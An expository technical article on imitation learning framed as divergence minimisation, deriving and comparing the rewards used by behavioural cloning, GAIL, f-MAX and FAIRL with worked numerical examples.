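# Imitation learning as divergence minimisation: adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, state marginal matching and the limits of copying behaviour

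## What does it mean to match a demonstrator's behaviour?

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of a task being done. The recordings might show a person driving, a hand guiding a robot arm, or another program playing a game. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

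Some imitation learning methods copy the demonstrator's actions directly. Others first work out a goal that would explain those actions, and still others train two neural networks against each other. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, and Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, independently described imitation as the problem of bringing the learner's distribution of behaviour close to the demonstrator's. On this view, the methods differ mainly in which distribution they compare and how they measure closeness.

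### Policies, rewards and two ways to imitate

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0(s)$ over starting states, and a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the action a turn of the steering wheel. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

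An MDP also has a reward function $r(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards over time, with a reward $t$ steps ahead weighted by $\gamma^t$. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which serves as an effective horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 steps. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return.

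In imitation learning, the learner observes demonstrations but not the reward. The demonstrations are sequences of states and actions from a policy $\pi_E$. Researchers call the demonstrator the "expert" regardless of how well it performs.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, name two main approaches. Behavioural cloning (BC) uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's actions from the demonstrated states. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, and a policy can then be trained to maximise that reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates routes through a city. BC might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, while IRL searches for the reward that best explains the choice of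 routes.

IRL is attractive because a reward is compact and can be reused in new situations. A learner that has inferred the driver's goal may still find a route when a street is closed. However, demonstrations do not determine the reward uniquely, since many reward functions can lead to the same best policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

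### Four things to match

"Behave like the demonstrator" can mean at least four things.

In the most direct reading, matching a demonstrator means choosing actions as the expert would in each state, so that $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is close to $\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)$. Measuring this closeness with a single number requires deciding how much each state counts. BC weights states by how often they appear in the demonstrations.

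Another reading concerns the state-action marginal, also known as the occupancy measure. This is the share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big[\,p_0(s) + \gamma\, p_1(s) + \gamma^2 p_2(s) + \dots\big]\;\pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $p_t(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. Without the discounting, which gives early steps more weight, the marginal would be the fraction of time the policy spends in each state over an endless run. Conventions vary a little. Ho and Ermon leave out the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so their version sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1, and Ke and colleagues average over a fixed number of steps $T$ with no discounting.

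Summing over actions gives the state marginal, $\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)$, which records where the policy goes but not what it does there. If the state is position alone, two cars that circle the same track at the same constant speed in opposite directions have identical state marginals over the long run, yet they never take the same action. For this sort of reason, Ghasemipour and colleagues say that matching state marginals is not, strictly, an imitation learning algorithm.

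The most demanding target is the distribution over whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. Ke and colleagues argue that this is the distribution we ideally want to match. But the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so estimating the distribution takes far too many samples, and they match state-action marginals instead.

How much is lost by falling back? For policies that look only at the current state, nothing, provided the match is exact. Ho and Ermon build on a theorem of Syed and colleagues from 2008, by which Markov policies and state-action marginals correspond one to one. From a marginal, division recovers the policy:

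$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}.$$

In the other direction, every marginal has to satisfy a bookkeeping condition. The time a policy spends in a state must equal the time it starts there plus the time it arrives there from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

Once the policy is fixed, this is a system of linear equations with exactly one solution. So a learner that matches the expert's state-action marginal also matches the expert's policy, and therefore the expert's distribution over trajectories.

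However, the correspondence fails in states that the expert never visits, where the division above is zero over zero. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) allows arbitrary actions in such states and drops those states from the problem. The correspondence still holds in the states that are visited. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that if two policies have equal marginals, they visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in those states. Matching therefore doesn't determine what the learner would do if a gust of wind pushed it into a state the expert never visited.

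The correspondence also assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on the current state. *IDIL* (2024), a paper on learning from experts with changing intentions, points out that this is often untrue of people. For example, one commuter might choose between two equally long routes at random on the first day and alternate after that, while another flips a coin every morning. Each goes left at the fork half the time, so their state-action marginals agree, but their trajectories over a week follow different patterns because only the second commuter can take the same route two days in a row.

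### Measuring the difference

What remains is to choose a measure of closeness. The f-divergences are a family of such measures, and they all work from the density ratio $u(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)/\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the expert's frequency divided by the learner's. Take any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and average it over the learner's behaviour:

$$D_f(\rho_E \,\Vert\, \rho_\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, f\big(u(s,a)\big).$$

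Where the two agree, $u = 1$ and the contribution is zero. The total cannot be negative, because $u$ averages 1 under the learner and a convex function's average is at least its value at the average. Four choices of $f$ matter here.

| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Written out | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $u \log u$ | $\sum \rho_E \log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ | infinite |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | $\sum \rho_\pi \log(\rho_\pi/\rho_E)$ | infinite |
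| Jensen-Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[u\log u - (u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\right]$ | average KL of $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ from their midpoint | $\log 2$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \lvert u-1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12\sum \lvert\rho_E-\rho_\pi\rvert$ | 1 |

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler. The table follows the convention of Xu, Li and Yu (2020) in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. Ke and colleagues list the same four functions but omit the ½ in front of the Jensen-Shannon one, so their Jensen-Shannon values are twice as large.

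The two KL divergences average the same log ratio, up to sign, over different behaviour. Forward KL, KL(expert || learner), averages over what the expert does, and becomes infinite if the expert sometimes does something the learner never does. Reverse KL, KL(learner || expert), averages over what the learner does, and becomes infinite if the learner sometimes does something the expert never does. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is positive wherever either is, so it is always finite.

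In practice a learner has samples from both marginals but no formula for either. Adversarial methods train a classifier, the discriminator, on those samples to estimate the ratio $u$.

### Splitting the divergence into states and actions

The KL divergences have a property that most of the family lacks: they split exactly into a part about states and a part about actions. Every state-action marginal is a product, $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

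$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a) \log \frac{\rho_E(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)} = \sum_{s} \rho_E(s) \log \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} + \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a) \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

In the notation of divergences,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s,a) \Vert \rho_\pi(s,a)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_E(s) \Vert \rho_\pi(s)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s) \Vert \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

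This is the chain rule for KL, a textbook identity that *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) states in general form and uses for control from examples. It is useful here because its action term is exactly the BC objective. That term expands to $-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$ plus a constant that does not depend on the learner, so minimising it makes the demonstrated actions as likely as possible.

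BC, then, minimises the forward KL between state-action marginals with the state term left out. The learner cannot set the state term independently, because its policy determines which states it visits. If the BC loss is exactly zero, the learner acts like the expert in every state the expert visits, so it never leaves those states and the state term is zero as well. Ghasemipour and colleagues stress that BC and the adversarial methods both recover the expert's policy at their optimum. The omission matters when the copy is imperfect, as it always is with limited data. Small mistakes can then lead the learner to unfamiliar states and more mistakes, a problem known as compounding errors. *Physical AI* notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running.

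The reverse KL splits in the same way, with the roles of expert and learner exchanged. Its action term averages $\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \Vert \pi_E(\cdot \mid s))$ over the states that the learner visits. This is harder to evaluate directly because it requires knowing what the expert would do in states that the demonstrations may not cover.

BC can also be described in terms of trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities. The expert and learner act in the same environment, so everything except the action probabilities cancels from the ratio of their trajectory probabilities, and over $T$ steps the forward KL between their trajectory distributions is $T$ times the BC loss. Ke and colleagues therefore say that BC minimises the full forward KL. This is consistent with the chain-rule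 description, which concerns a different distribution.

Ke and colleagues also prove that an f-divergence between trajectory distributions is never smaller than the same divergence between average state-action marginals, because discarding the order of events can only hide differences. Together with the chain rule, this implies that if the BC loss is $\varepsilon$, the forward KL between the $T$-step marginals lies between $\varepsilon$ and $T\varepsilon$. That range is wide for a long task, and the BC loss alone does not determine where the divergence falls within it.

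A learner can also match the demonstrator's transitions, which are pairs of successive states. This target lies between matching states and matching state-action pairs. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) uses the chain rule to show that the KL divergence between the learner's and demonstrator's transition marginals never exceeds the KL divergence between their state-action marginals. Several actions may produce the same transition, and comparing transitions cannot distinguish them.

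### A road and a ditch

Suppose a car is either on the road or in a ditch. On the road, the expert and the learner behave identically, and the car slips into the ditch with probability 0.01 per step. In the ditch, the driver can either stay put or steer back, which always returns the car to the road on the next step. The expert steers back with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.1.

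In the long run, the car must enter the ditch as often as it leaves. If $b$ is the probability of steering back, then $0.01 \times \rho(\text{road}) = b \times \rho(\text{ditch})$, which gives $\rho(\text{ditch}) = 0.01/(0.01+b)$. The expert spends $0.01/0.91$, or 1.1%, of its time in the ditch, while the learner spends $0.01/0.11$, or 9.1%.

The policies differ only in the ditch, where the KL between their action choices is $0.9\ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.758$ nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). By the symmetry of the numbers it is the same in both directions. BC weights this by the expert's time in the ditch: $0.011 \times 1.758 \approx 0.019$. The state term of the forward KL is

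$$0.011 \ln\frac{0.011}{0.091} + 0.989 \ln\frac{0.989}{0.909} \approx 0.060.$$

For the reverse KL, the weights are the learner's own frequencies.

| | State term | Action term | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.060 | 0.019 (the BC loss) | 0.079 |
| Reverse KL | 0.115 | 0.160 | 0.275 |

In the ditch, the learner does nearly the opposite of what the expert does, but its BC loss is still tiny because only about 11 in every thousand demonstration steps take place there. The learner spends eight times as long in the ditch as the expert. This difference in where they spend their time accounts for three quarters of the forward KL, but the BC loss leaves it out. The reverse KL's action term is eight times the BC loss because it weights the mistake by how often the learner makes it.

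The divergences have different scales, so reverse KL is not a better measure just because its total is larger. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same two drivers is only 0.027. With enough demonstrations of the ditch, BC would learn to steer back, so the example does not prove that BC must fail. The mismatch is also large under forward KL, the objective that BC minimises, when it is measured between whole trajectories. Over a drive of 100 steps that starts on the road, it is about 1.9 nats.

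### What closeness guarantees

So far closeness has been a goal with no stated payoff. The payoff comes from a simple fact about the return, which depends on the policy only through its state-action marginal:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The return is linear in the marginal. Since the reward in an MDP depends on nothing but state and action, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, explains, two policies with similar marginals earn similar long-term reward. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, subtracting one return from the other gives

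$$\lvert J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \rvert \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \lvert \rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a) \rvert.$$

The sum on the right is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, and Xu and colleagues prove the bound in that form. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) states it with half the constant. This version holds when rewards run from 0 to $R_{\max}$, but the bound is too small when they run from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$.

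The bound depends on the reward only through its size, so it holds for every reward within the range, even if nobody knows which one applies. Matching marginals matters mainly because a learner that gets close enough will do about as well as the demonstrator on whatever the demonstrator was being scored on.

The bound is also tight, because its two sides are equal when the reward is $R_{\max}$ wherever the expert's frequency is higher and $-R_{\max}$ wherever the learner's is. In the car example, that reward is $+1$ for each step on the road or spent steering back, and $-1$ for each step spent sitting in the ditch. The expert averages 0.998 per step and the learner 0.836. The gap of about 0.161 equals the L1 distance between their marginals (the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out because these are averages per step). A more natural reward, $+1$ on the road and $-1$ anywhere in the ditch, gives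 a gap of 0.160, which is close to the worst case.

Methods that minimise a KL divergence have a weaker form of this guarantee. Pinsker's inequality bounds the L1 distance by $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, for either direction of the KL. For the two drivers, the bound is 0.40 from the forward KL and 0.74 from the reverse, while the true distance is 0.16. Both bounds are loose, and they are a poor guide to which divergence will produce the better driver.

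Because the bound is on an absolute value, a learner whose marginal is close to the expert's cannot do much worse or much better than the expert. The expert in this example still leaves the car in the ditch one time in ten when it could steer out. A learner that matches it perfectly will do so at the same rate, even if anyone watching could tell that the driver wanted to be on the road.

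## How does a discriminator turn a divergence into a reward?

To reduce a divergence, a learner has to estimate the density ratio $u$ from samples. In a small grid world it could count visits, but a simulated robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds that almost never repeats exactly. Adversarial methods instead train a function that scores state-action pairs and use the score as the policy's reward. Each divergence requires a different score, and one of the published scores appears to be wrong.

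The differences are easy to see in a one-step problem with a single state and two options, A and B. The expert chooses A 60% of the time, and the learner chooses each option half the time. The ratio $u$ is therefore 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and any sensible reward should lead the learner to choose A more often.

### A bound that samples can estimate

A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines, and it touches one of them at every point. Its height at $u$ is therefore the height of the highest tangent line there. The convex conjugate $f^*$ records where these lines cross the vertical axis, since the tangent with slope $t$ crosses it at $-f^*(t)$:

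$$f^*(t) = \sup_u\,[\,tu - f(u)\,], \qquad f(u) = \sup_t\,[\,tu - f^*(t)\,].$$

Now put the second formula into the definition of an f-divergence, and allow a different slope $T(s,a)$ for each state-action pair. Because $\rho_\pi u = \rho_E$, the result is

$$D_f(\rho_E \,\Vert\, \rho_\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[T(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f^*(T(s,a))].$$

Both terms on the right are averages, so we can estimate them from samples. Every function $T$ gives a valid lower bound, which is exact when $T = f'(u)$, the slope of $f$ at the true ratio $u$. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan derived this bound in 2010. In 2016 Nowozin and colleagues applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data.

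For the forward KL, $f'(u) = 1 + \log u$ and $f^*(t) = e^{t-1}$. In the one-step problem, the best $T$ is 1.182 for A and 0.777 for B. The first average is then 1.020 and the second is exactly 1. Their difference of 0.020 is the forward KL between expert and learner. Setting $T = 1$ for both options gives a bound of 0, which is valid but uninformative because KL divergence is never negative.

The estimate can therefore be too low when $T$ is poor. Ke and colleagues point out that their reverse KL method stacks two lower bounds, because the divergence between marginals is no larger than the divergence between trajectories. A policy can lower the estimate without lowering the real divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues cite evidence that sample-based lower bounds can seriously underestimate a KL divergence. They estimate the ratio with a classifier instead, though they know of no formal guarantee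 for that approach either.

### The f-MAX loop

The learner wants a policy that makes the divergence small, and the bound needs a $T$ that makes it tight. Together these give a contest:

$$\min_\pi \max_T\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[T(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f^*(T(s,a))].$$

f-MAX, the scheme of Ghasemipour and colleagues, alternates between the two players.

1. Run the current policy to collect state-action pairs, and adjust $T$ to raise the bound.
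2. Give each pair the reward $f^*(T(s,a))$, and use reinforcement learning to improve the policy on that reward.

The policy affects only the second average, which enters with a minus sign, so lowering the bound means raising the average of $f^*(T)$ over the learner's behaviour. Apart from a constant factor, that average is the return for a reward of $f^*(T)$, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. The f-VIM algorithm of Ke and colleagues uses the same loop, with one gradient step per player in each round.

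Ghasemipour and colleagues use a convergence proof from the original GAN paper to show that the learner's state-action marginal converges to the expert's if $T$ is optimal in every round and the policy changes slowly. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, stress that the reward describes only the current policy and can become invalid after a large update.

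A large update can increase the divergence, as the one-step problem shows. The forward KL reward, derived below, is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A learner that fully optimises this reward will always choose A and never B, which the expert chooses 40% of the time, so the forward KL becomes infinite. A smaller step, to choosing A 55% of the time and B 45%, instead cuts the divergence from 0.020 to 0.005. Ho and Ermon describe an earlier algorithm that limits the step explicitly by using trust region policy optimisation, an update that keeps the new policy close to the old one.

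### The discriminator's logit is the log ratio

A designer could train a separate $T$ for each divergence. The more common route, according to Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, is to train one ordinary classifier and compute every reward from it. The classifier $D(s,a)$ outputs the probability that a pair came from the expert, and training maximises

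$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

A single pair contributes $\rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1-D)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $\rho_E/D = \rho_\pi/(1-D)$, and so

$$D = \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_E + \rho_\pi} = \frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log u.$$

The logit $\ell$ is the network's output before a sigmoid function converts it to a probability. At the optimum, it equals the log density ratio. In the one-step problem, $D$ is 0.545 for A and 0.444 for B, so the logits are 0.182 and −0.223.

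This holds when the classifier sees equal numbers of expert and learner samples. Otherwise, as Arenz and Neumann show, the logit also contains the log of the ratio of expert to learner samples. With four learner samples for every expert sample, each logit is too low by $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A reward of $\log u$ only shifts by a constant, but a reward of $\log(1+u)$ becomes $\log(1+u/4)$, which has a different shape.

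The classifier's objective is also a variational bound in its own right. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence the optimal $T$ is $\log 2D$, up to a factor that depends on the convention, and substituting it gives the classification objective plus $2\log 2$. At the optimum this sum is twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. (Ke and colleagues print a minus sign between the two terms of the objective, where their own derivation requires a plus.)

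### How GAIL arrives at the same place

Ho and Ermon reached adversarial imitation from inverse reinforcement learning. They work with a cost $c(s,a)$, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and look for the cost that best separates the expert from every other policy:

$$\max_c\; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_\pi\, -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the causal entropy, the expected discounted sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ under the policy $\pi$. It is high when the policy spreads probability over many actions. The regulariser $\psi$ is a convex penalty on cost functions. Without it, a flexible cost function could overfit a small set of demonstrations.

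Ho and Ermon then ask which policy would result from running reinforcement learning on the cost found this way. The optimal cost and the optimal policy form a saddle point, so the order of maximising and minimising can be swapped. For a given policy, what remains for the cost to maximise is the sum of $(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,c$ minus $\psi(c)$, and the largest value of that expression is by definition the convex conjugate $\psi^*$. The resulting policy is

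$$\arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E).$$

The cost function no longer appears. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching marginals, and $\psi$ determines how the procedure measures the mismatch.

If $\psi$ is constant, any mismatch with the expert's marginal carries an infinite penalty, so the learner must copy it exactly. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs, and matching the data exactly would forbid all the missing pairs. At the other extreme, $\psi$ can be zero for a small class of costs and infinite for the rest. The learner then only has to do as well as the expert on the costs in that class. Ho and Ermon connect this choice to older apprenticeship learning methods, which can fail to imitate when no cost in the class explains the expert's behaviour.

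GAIL uses a penalty between these extremes. A general formula from Ghasemipour and colleagues shows how to construct one for any f-divergence:

$$\psi_f(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f^*(c) - c] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \psi_f^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \sup_c\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f^*(c)] = D_f(\rho_\pi \,\Vert\, \rho_E).$$

The two $\rho_E\,c$ terms cancel, leaving the variational bound with expert and learner exchanged. This loses no generality, because replacing $f(u)$ with $u f(1/u)$ swaps the arguments of any f-divergence. However, $u \log u$ now produces the reverse KL.

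For the Jensen-Shannon divergence without the factor of ½, the penalty on the cost $c$ of an expert pair is $-\log(2 - e^c) - c$. The penalty is zero at $c = 0$ and grows roughly linearly as the cost becomes very negative. It becomes infinite as the cost rises towards $\log 2$, which rules out cost functions that rate the demonstrations very badly. The maximising cost is $\log\frac{2}{1+u}$, so the reward is $\log(1+u)$ minus the constant $\log 2$.

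Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that f-MAX fits inside Ho and Ermon's framework except for the entropy term, which GAIL keeps with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A learner rewarded for randomness will not match the expert exactly. For example, with the reverse KL in a one-step problem, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_E^{1/(1+\lambda)}$. If the expert chooses between two actions 90/10 and $\lambda = 1$, the learner chooses between them 75/25.

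### Why the gradient matters as well as the value

A reward of $-f(u)$ seems simpler. The divergence is the learner's average of $f(u)$, so the expected value of this reward is exactly minus the divergence, and maximising it would appear to minimise the divergence.

The trouble is that $u$ depends on the policy. When the policy changes, its expected reward changes for two reasons:

$$\nabla \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi\, r = \sum_{s,a} r\, \nabla\rho_\pi + \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi\, \nabla r.$$

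The first term captures changes in which pairs the learner visits, and the second captures changes in their reward. Reinforcement learning computes only the first term because it treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment. A reward can therefore have the right expected value and still change the policy in the wrong direction.

To find a reward that works, differentiate the divergence itself. Each pair contributes $\rho_\pi f(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, and its derivative with respect to $\rho_\pi$ is $f(u) - u f'(u)$. Hence

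$$-\nabla D_f(\rho_E \,\Vert\, \rho_\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \big[\,u f'(u) - f(u)\,\big]\, \nabla\rho_\pi.$$

The bracketed term is the reward that gives the policy step the right gradient. It equals $f^*(f'(u))$, because the supremum that defines $f^*(t)$ occurs where the slope of $f$ equals $t$. The f-MAX loop therefore uses the right reward when $T$ is optimal. Arenz and Neumann write the reward in the same form, and *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) derives $f^*(T)$ from the policy gradient theorem. Ho and Ermon use the same principle when they calculate a policy gradient with the maximising cost held fixed.

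Adding a constant to the reward does not change the learner's gradient, because the frequencies always sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. The slope of the reward is $u f''(u)$, which is never negative for a convex $f$. So for every f-divergence, a correct reward must never fall as the expert's share of a pair grows relative to the learner's.

The following table sets out the main methods, with constants and positive factors dropped from the rewards.

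| Method | What it minimises | Reward in the policy step |
|---|---|---|
| BC | $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \Vert \pi)]$ | none (supervised learning) |
| DAgger | the same KL, averaged over states that all policies so far have visited | none (the expert labels those states) |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon divergence $-\ \lambda H(\pi)$ | $\log(1+u) = -\log(1-D)$ |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_E)$ | $\log u = \log D - \log(1-D)$ |
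| f-MAX, forward KL | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \Vert \rho_\pi)$ | $u = D/(1-D)$ |

DAgger (dataset aggregation) is an interactive version of BC. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner visited, and these labels are added to the training set. The entry in the table follows Ghasemipour and colleagues, who describe what DAgger trains on. Ke and colleagues associate DAgger with total variation because its loss gives an upper bound on the total variation between trajectory distributions. This is compatible with the table entry, since it describes what the training controls.

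Ghasemipour and colleagues call the reverse KL method AIRL, although the original AIRL uses a discriminator with a special structure. The simple recipe happens to work for the reverse KL because $-f(u) = \log u$ is the correct reward. The two recipes differ by $u f'(u)$, which is the constant −1 when $f = -\log u$. Checking the simple recipe only on the reverse KL would therefore reveal no problem.

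### Two different rewards called GAIL

GAIL's reward differs between papers. Chirra and colleagues use $-\log(1-D)$, as in the table, while Ghasemipour and colleagues give it as $\log D$. Both use $D$ for the probability that a sample came from the expert, so the two formulas define different rewards.

Both rewards rise with $u$, but at different rates. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive. It is nearly flat where the learner goes much more often than the expert, and rises steadily where the expert goes more often. The reward $\log D$ is always negative, steep where the learner goes too often, and nearly flat elsewhere. This difference explains why Ghasemipour and colleagues describe the GAIL reward as only discouraging the learner from exceeding the expert's frequency, while Chirra and colleagues say it only encourages the learner to catch up where it falls short.

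The gradient test shows what $\log D$ does. At the optimum,

$$\log D = \log u - \log(1+u),$$

which is the reverse KL reward minus the reward for twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A policy trained on it therefore reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_E)$ minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This combination is still an f-divergence, because the corresponding $f$ has second derivative $1/(u^2(1+u))$, which is positive. So $\log D$ is a legitimate reward for imitation, but its objective is not the Jensen-Shannon divergence that the GAIL label suggests. Chirra and colleagues keep the two apart by calling $\log D$ "GAIL-heuristic" and listing its divergence as unnamed.

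The sign of the reward can matter too. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best when every episode has the same length, or the same chance of ending at each step. But in a game that ends when the player dies, a learner can get more total reward by dying early if every reward is negative, or by staying alive if every reward is positive. Chirra and colleagues suspect this is why the mostly negative rewards, $\log D$ and $\log u$, did poorly in their tests on small arcade games.

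### Does the forward KL leave no signal?

Ghasemipour and colleagues say that f-MAX works for most choices of $f$ but not for the forward KL. Their argument is short. With an optimal $T$, the reward is $u$, and its average over the learner's behaviour is

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} = \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a) = 1.$$

Whatever the policy does, the expected reward is 1. They conclude that there is no signal to train the policy.

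The calculation is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because the average stays at 1 only if the discriminator readjusts after each change in the policy, and it is held fixed during the policy step. In the one-step problem, A gives a reward of 1.2 and B gives 0.8, so a learner that moves from 50/50 to 55/45 raises its average reward from 1 to 1.02. The average returns to 1 when the discriminator readjusts, but by then the forward KL has dropped to a quarter of its earlier value. By the product rule, the derivative of the average reward has two parts that always cancel, one from the change in the policy and one from the change in the reward. Reinforcement learning follows only the first, which is exactly minus the gradient of the forward KL.

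The forward KL algorithm of Ke and colleagues uses this reward. Their discriminator outputs a number $V$, and the policy's reward is $e^{V-1}$, which equals $u$ when the discriminator is optimal.

The forward KL still has a practical problem, because its reward $u = e^\ell$ is almost zero wherever the learner goes far more often than the expert. With a logit of −10 the reward is about 0.00005, and moving to a pair with a logit of −9 raises it by less than 0.0001. The reverse KL reward rises by a full point over the same distance. A learner that starts far from the expert and never reaches an expert-like state would learn very little from these near-zero forward KL rewards. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) report a related problem with a method that learns a reward from a demonstrated distribution over states. When the learner's trajectories were far from the expert's, their exact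 gradient gave little supervision, so they mixed expert trajectories into the calculation. The weak signal comes from a poor starting point and limited samples, not from the constant average.

### FAIRL's reward points the wrong way

Believing that f-MAX could not handle the forward KL, Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed a replacement called FAIRL. It keeps the plain classifier and changes only the reward, to $-\ell e^\ell$, or

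$$r = -u \log u.$$

Their derivation confirms that the reward has the right expected value, because $\sum \rho_\pi (-u\log u) = -\sum \rho_E \log u = -\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \Vert \rho_\pi)$. The reward is the simple recipe, $-f(u)$, applied to $f(u) = u \log u$. The derivation does not check the gradient with the reward held fixed.

The next table applies all the rewards to the one-step problem, where the learner chooses A less often than the expert does.

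| Reward | A ($u = 1.2$) | B ($u = 0.8$) | The learner moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log u$ (reverse KL) | 0.182 | −0.223 | A |
| $\log(1+u)$ (Jensen-Shannon) | 0.788 | 0.588 | A |
| $\log D$ | −0.606 | −0.811 | A |
| $u$ (forward KL) | 1.2 | 0.8 | A |
| $-u\log u$ (FAIRL) | −0.219 | 0.179 | B |

FAIRL's average reward is −0.020, exactly minus the forward KL. But the reward is higher for B, which the learner already overuses. If the learner follows the reward to 40/60, the forward KL quadruples to 0.081, and the rewards become −0.608 for A and 0.270 for B, which strengthens the preference for B. A learner that starts at 70/30 instead drifts towards always choosing A. The expert's own 60/40 is an unstable equilibrium, so small deviations from it grow.

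The slope of $-u\log u$ is $-(1+\log u)$, which is positive below $u = 1/e \approx 0.37$ and negative above it. A correct reward for an f-divergence never has a negative slope, so FAIRL's reward is not correct for the forward KL or any other f-divergence. Near a match, where $u$ is close to 1, FAIRL's reward is approximately the forward KL reward with its sign reversed.

It is even possible to say what the policy step does increase. Differentiating

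$$\tfrac12 \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\,(\log u)^2$$

with respect to $\rho_\pi$ gives $-u \log u$. With an optimal discriminator, small policy steps and no entropy bonus, a learner trained on FAIRL's reward therefore climbs the average squared log ratio. That quantity is zero when the learner matches the expert and positive otherwise.

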